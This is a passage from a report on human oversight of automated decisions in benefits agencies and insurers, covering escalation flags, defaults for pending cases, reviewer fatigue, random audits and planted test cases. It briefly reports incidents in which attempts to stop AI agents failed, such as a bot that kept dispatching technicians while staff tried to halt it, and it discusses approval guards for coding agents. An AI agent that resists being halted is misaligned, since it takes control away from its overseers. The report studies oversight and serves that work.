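Software can record most of these details in a fixed format. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, describe a question with a named recipient, a set of permitted answers, a deadline and a default if nobody replies. In one scenario, a staff chatbot can't determine whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as leave for a birth. It offers the personnel team the options "same", "different" and "decide case by case", with the last as the default. The team's answer then goes into the chatbot's store of policies, so the question need not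 come up again. This saves time, but a careless answer would also apply to every later adoption, so somebody should check an answer before it becomes a rule.

The draft also records an agent's decision to abstain separately from a failure to reply, and gives a reason such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. An organisation could use the reason to decide who should receive the case. For instance, the claimant's employer might be able to supply missing evidence, but only a lawyer or policy official can resolve a conflict between two rules.

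In another scenario, a caller reporting a car accident mentions that they were on the way to their mother's funeral. The claim is an ordinary size, but the insurer has a policy on vulnerable customers, so the agent sends the case to a senior handler, who has to look at it within four hours. These scenarios are illustrations from a company promoting its own standard. Shahid and colleagues do not report testing whether flags in this form lead to better decisions.

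Even a well-written flag is useless if the person who receives it can't act on it. Colleen Taylor understood what was wrong with Robodebt and told her managers, but she had no authority to stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says reviewers need the power to stop or reverse an agent's actions.

### What happens while the case waits

Stopping an agent can be harder than it sounds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied Alibaba) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it in time, and in 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to halt it. Publicly reported incidents are not a fair sample, so the counts do not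 show how common such failures are. But the incidents show why a flag has to pause the action it concerns, not just send a message.

*SARC* would have the software refuse the action if nobody answers in time. In its example, an agent tries to place an order worth at least €50,000, and the order does not go through unless a manager approves it within 600 seconds. Refusal works well here because the company can usually place the order later. If the usual wait for a reviewer is longer than the time in which a mistake can still be undone, *SARC* requires more staff, a different trigger for flags or a ban on that action.

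While a flagged case awaits a decision, a benefits agency has to choose a default by comparing what each outcome would do to the person in the meantime and how much of the harm could be put right afterwards. It can't reject every proposal by default, because rejection keeps the money coming when the agent has proposed to stop a payment but leaves someone without an income when it has proposed to start one.

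Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent doubts whether a man is still entitled to $500 a fortnight, and a reviewer needs four weeks to decide. If the payments continue and he turns out not to be entitled, the agency has lost up to $1,000. If they stop and he was entitled, he falls behind on his rent, and the harm comes to $3,000 even if he later gets the money back. Continuing the payments is better unless the chance that he is not entitled exceeds 75 per cent, the point at which the expected losses are equal (0.75 × $1,000 = 0.25 × $3,000).

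The decision is easier when the case involves a penalty, because postponing it for four weeks usually does the agency little harm, while collecting it can take money the person needs for food. Michigan seized Grant Bauserman's tax refund although he had protested on time. A penalty also should not take effect just because the person did not answer a letter, since they may never have seen it.

Continuing to pay during a review also has risks. The Dutch tax office tightened its checks partly because a criminal group had collected benefits and disappeared. An honest recipient may also face a large debt if the review takes months. An agency can limit both risks by continuing only payments that have already begun, setting a deadline for the reviewer's decision, and warning the person that they may have to repay some of the money. New applicants are harder to protect because they have no earlier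 payment to continue, so a small advance may be the best compromise.

### Whether to flag more cases or fewer

People who want more escalation usually argue from the harm a missed case can do. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used 125 deliberately difficult actions to test a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need approval. Turan counted letting the most dangerous actions through as 50 times worse than interrupting someone needlessly. Under that weighting, the best policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer, as long as the reviewer never made a mistake.

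Turan then simulated a reviewer who catches every danger in the first 25 reviews, becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, and never falls below 20 per cent. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64 per cent of actions let 42 per cent through. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation can't establish what share of actions to send. The assumed decline does fit the results from the paid testers of Claude Code, who stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

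The same simulation also provides an argument for escalation. Sending everything to a reviewer who stayed fresh for 50 reviews let through 39 per cent, less than the best policy let through with the weaker reviewer. Extra capacity helped more than a better threshold. An agency that can hire reviewers, or divide the work so that nobody reads for too long, may not have to choose between missing cases and exhausting its staff.

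Delay is a separate objection, and adding reviewers only partly addresses it. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, the threshold for referral was a 2 per cent chance of error ($40 / $2,000), but that included only the cost of the reviewer's time. If a claimant also suffers $200 of harm while waiting for her money, each referral costs $240 and the threshold rises to 12 per cent. Cases with a 5 per cent chance of error would then go through without review. If her payments continue during the review, most of that harm is avoided and the threshold falls back towards 2 per cent. How many cases an agent should flag therefore depends partly on how the agency treats people while they wait.

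## Finding the errors that nobody reports

Flags, overrides and appeals reveal only the errors that the agent, the staff or the people affected caught. The miss rate also depends on how many errors all of them missed.

An agency can estimate how many errors its usual checks miss by reviewing a random sample of the remaining decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that flags, overrides and appeals draw attention to 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions, and that 300 of these prove wrong. The agency then picks 1,000 of the other 99,000 at random and has reviewers decide them again from fresh evidence, without seeing the machine's answer. If 15 are wrong, it can estimate that 1.5 per cent of the 99,000, or 1,485 decisions, are wrong. By that estimate, the usual checks caught 300 of about 1,785 errors and missed 83 per cent. Because of chance in the sampling, the true miss rate could plausibly be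 anywhere from 73 to 89 per cent.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check 300 random decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^300. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, and even less at higher rates. The agency can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For larger samples, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions checked.

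| Random files checked, none wrong | Error rate, at 95% confidence | Errors that could remain in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below 9.5% | Up to 9,500 |
| 300 | Below 1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Up to 100 |

The total number of decisions hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. A single error among the 300 files would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

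### Errors confined to a small group

Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 decisions concern fruit pickers and that the machine gets every one wrong. If every other decision is right, the overall error rate is only 0.5 per cent. A random sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of including no pickers (0.995^300). The agency would then report, correctly, that its error rate was below 1 per cent. Even if the sample included one picker, reviewers could easily mistake a single error in 300 files for a clerical slip.

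A sample of 30 pickers would reveal the problem immediately. Even if the machine got only a tenth of pickers' cases wrong, 30 files would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one error. The agency has to weight the groups by their real size when it combines them. If it checked 50 pickers and 250 other people and found 50 errors, the raw error rate would be 17 per cent, although the machine gets only 0.5 per cent of all decisions wrong.

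Knowing which groups to sample is harder, because the file may have no field that identifies someone as a fruit picker. An agency can start from what its rule assumes and look for people who are likely to be exceptions. If the rule assumes steady pay, the agency could sample people who work for orchards or who reported no earnings for months.

### Why targeted checks find more errors

Most files in a random sample are correct, so agencies usually prefer to check the files most likely to be wrong. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) examines two models that the Dutch tax office used to choose which tax returns to check. A fairly simple model for VAT refunds raised the share of selected returns with errors from 17 to 34 per cent, which brought in about €60 million more a year. A model for income tax worked less well because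 it did not show specifically where the error might be, so inspectors still had to check each return by hand.

With the VAT model, each check found twice as many errors, but inspectors learn little from this about the returns the model passed over. In an invented example, a model selects 1,000 of 10,000 returns and inspectors find errors in 340 of them. If 500 of the 10,000 returns are wrong, 160 wrong returns remain among the other 9,000, a rate of less than 2 per cent. If 1,700 are wrong, 1,360 remain, or about 15 per cent. Inspectors find errors in 34 per cent of the returns they check in both cases, so they would have to check a sample of the 9,000 to find out which is true.

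The Dutch models also selected only returns suspected of declaring too little tax, so they missed people who had declared too much by mistake. The Netherlands Court of Audit recommended correcting both kinds of error, and the government said it would adapt the models.

An agency can mix the two kinds of check. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out risky requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff receive high-risk requests mixed with control cases, and they aren't shown risk scores or told which requests the model chose. The model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk.

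The department still could not tell from this comparison how much fraud there was. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top official, explains that the department had no formal random enquiry programme for advances and had to infer the amount from wider statistics. Its estimate for 2024–25 was between nothing and £60 million. Over three years, the model had led staff to reject about 7,000 requests, directly saving less than £5 million.

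### The random audit of US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much they get, and a permanent audit measures how accurately they do it. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, from the US Department of Agriculture, describes the process:

1. Each state reviews a sample of household cases every month. Together the states review about 50,000 a year.
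2. The reviewer checks the household's circumstances against several sources and interviews the household.
3. The department re-examines about half of these cases.
4. It estimates each state's error rate statistically from both sets of reviews.
5. It averages the state rates, giving more weight to states that pay out more in benefits.

The interview can reveal a fact that was never in the file, such as seasonal work. The audit also does not depend on complaints.

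USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. Suppose ten households should each get $200, but one gets $300 and another gets $100. The state has spent the right total, $2,000, but its payment errors come to $200, or 10 per cent. The 10.62 per cent is neither the share of households with a wrong payment nor the amount the government would save by eliminating errors. It is not a fraud rate either, since most errors are unintentional.

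The main rate also leaves out people whom a state wrongly refused. A commentator quoted in Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* points out that separate figures cover those mistakes, so a state could improve its rate while an eligible family went without food assistance.

States each sample about 1,000 cases a year on average, and some question whether that is enough to be representative, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. A random sample of that size can represent even a large state, but not very precisely. If the error rate were a simple share of cases, a state with a true rate of 6 per cent would get a result between about 4.5 and 7.5 per cent in 95 years out of 100. A group that made up 0.5 per cent of cases would contribute only about five cases to the sample.

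### How penalties and AI tools may change the states' behaviour

That imprecision will soon matter more, because states with error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of SNAP benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. The federal government has always paid the full cost. All but ten states were over 6 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to Payments Dive.

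A state that distributes $1 billion in benefits would save $50 million by cutting its error rate from 6.1 to 5.9 per cent, even though this would remove only $2 million of errors. That gives the state a strong reason to fix the causes of errors, but it could also lower its rate by demanding so much paperwork that some eligible people give up, or by refusing doubtful applicants, since wrongful refusals do not count towards the main rate.

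States also have a reason to find fewer errors in their own reviews, which makes the federal re-examination more important. The National Governors Association complains that the department slows the response to errors by limiting how far a state's quality control staff can work with its policy staff. Removing these limits entirely would be risky, because they make it harder for people who want a low error rate to influence the reviewers.

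Several states are buying AI tools to lower their error rates. Michigan's tool checks cases for possible errors before staff approve them. In three months, it ran 17,500 checks and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per check. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. Nevada has spent about $1 million on software that ranks cases by risk of error. The vendor reports that the software helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the software has not caused wrongful denials or delays.

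The amounts these tools find cannot show how much they miss. The quality control sample can help because it includes cases the tools passed as correct. If a state recorded the tool's result for each sampled case, it could calculate how many of the incorrect payments the tool had missed.

### Britain's test of a model that selects benefit claims

Since 2022 DWP has been checking existing Universal Credit claims through Targeted Case Reviews. It had reviewed more than a million claims by March 2025 and aimed to employ the equivalent of 5,930 full-time reviewers, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, fewer than DWP had expected.

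A better way of choosing claims could therefore spare many people a needless review. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) reproduces a minister's answer from December 2024, which said that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these cases. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to select them. The department said that staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

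A month before that report, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those were upheld, and how the results differed between groups such as disabled people. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, because a case review checks whether a claim is correct and need not be a fraud investigation. But the reply included no figures on how selection affects different groups.

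Britain already has a random sample that could help assess the new model. DWP measures fraud and error in five or six benefits each year, and the benefits it sampled for 2025–26 made up 91 per cent of spending. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the resulting estimate for Universal Credit, where 8.5 per cent of spending was overpaid, down from 9.7 per cent the year before. The department could measure the new model's miss rate by running it on the Universal Credit claims in this sample and calculating the share of incorrect claims that the model scored as low risk.

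The department would also have to decide which errors to count. Its main statistics include £1.2 billion that officials underpaid across all benefits, but leave out another £3.7 billion, published separately, that people missed because of their own mistakes. A model trained only to find overpayments would not be designed to select claimants who were getting too little.

### Planted cases

A random audit measures how often the final decisions are wrong. An agency can test how well its reviewers are checking by planting files with known errors in their queue, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each tester's coding session. The agency has to remove the planted files before they take effect.

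The results make the override rate easier to interpret. Suppose reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors, never change a correct decision, and override 0.5 per cent of ordinary decisions. If they catch real errors at the same 40 per cent rate, the machine is wrong in 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25 per cent, of cases. With only 20 planted errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.6 per cent.

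Reviewers may also find planted errors easier to spot than real ones, and the agency can plant only the kinds of error it already knows. Planted cases are therefore more useful for comparing working conditions, for example to test whether reviewers catch fewer errors late in the day or when they read 40 files instead of 20.

### When several reversals should halt a rule

If 7 per cent of people with a wrong decision appeal, as in the invented example at the start, three successful appeals with the same cause suggest about 43 wrong decisions. An agency could decide in advance what happens at that point:

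1. Reviewers record the cause of each reversal.
2. After the third reversal with the same cause, the rule can no longer refuse or reduce a benefit or create a debt without a person deciding the case. The agency also pauses collection of existing debts based on it.
3. Reviewers check a random sample of other decisions made under the rule.
4. If the fault is general, the agency corrects the decisions of everyone affected, including people who never appealed. If not, it switches the rule back on.

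Three is an arbitrary number. When a rule is applied a million times a year, three decisions will soon be reversed over lost documents, and the agency might reasonably check a sample of decisions before halting the rule. But if a tribunal finds that the rule itself is unlawful, one reversal should be enough. Under this procedure, Carney's ruling of March 2017 would have stopped Robodebt's averaging while the department either appealed or changed its method.

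A halt also delays collecting debts that people really owe, such as the cleaner's in the Robodebt example, though perhaps only by a few weeks. Reopening old decisions takes longer, but Michigan discovered most of its wrong fraud findings only by re-examining cases that nobody had appealed.

### Objections to random audits

The most obvious objection to random checks is their cost. At $40 a file, 300 reviews cost $12,000, and home visits or interviews would cost more. If targeted checks find errors in 34 per cent of files and random ones in 5 per cent, switching 300 checks from targeted to random also means correcting about 87 fewer decisions. That matters when staff are already overstretched, as at the Dutch tax office, which found about a million potential errors a year and could check only 350,000. But an agency that never checks at random may not notice when its model starts to miss a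 new kind of error, so it makes sense to reserve at least a small share of checks for random files.

Reviews can also be distressing, and a random audit imposes them on people whom nobody suspects. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports on a woman whose claim the department kept reviewing although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. She faced case reviews meant to find incorrect claims, but a request for bank statements is just as intrusive when the claimant is chosen at random. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) draw on interviews with 22 claimants in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of these case reviews, and expect the scheme to reach millions of people.

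An agency can reduce the burden by checking records it already holds before it contacts anyone, and by continuing payments during the audit. It could also excuse people it has recently reviewed, although the sample would then no longer cover them. Some unfairness is harder to avoid because states have to recover any overpayment that a SNAP audit finds, so a sampled household may get a bill that an identical household outside the sample does not.

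The most serious objection is that auditors may repeat the machine's mistake. If auditors had checked 300 Robodebt debts by averaging each person's income again, they might have found no errors and reported, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below 1 per cent. The DWP advances model has a milder form of this problem, because the department counts a referral as correct if a member of staff rejects the request, even if the rejection is wrong.

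Auditors also need some independence from the people whose work they check. Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) reports that the DWP admitted that auditors checking the quality of benefit assessments were on secondment from the private companies that carried out the assessments. US rules for food assistance are stricter in at least one respect, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Reporting System* bars local staff from taking part in management reviews of their own areas.

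An independent auditor would still have missed Robodebt's error if they had averaged a year's pay, as the department did. To find the error, an auditor has to start from what the law requires and obtain the payslips.
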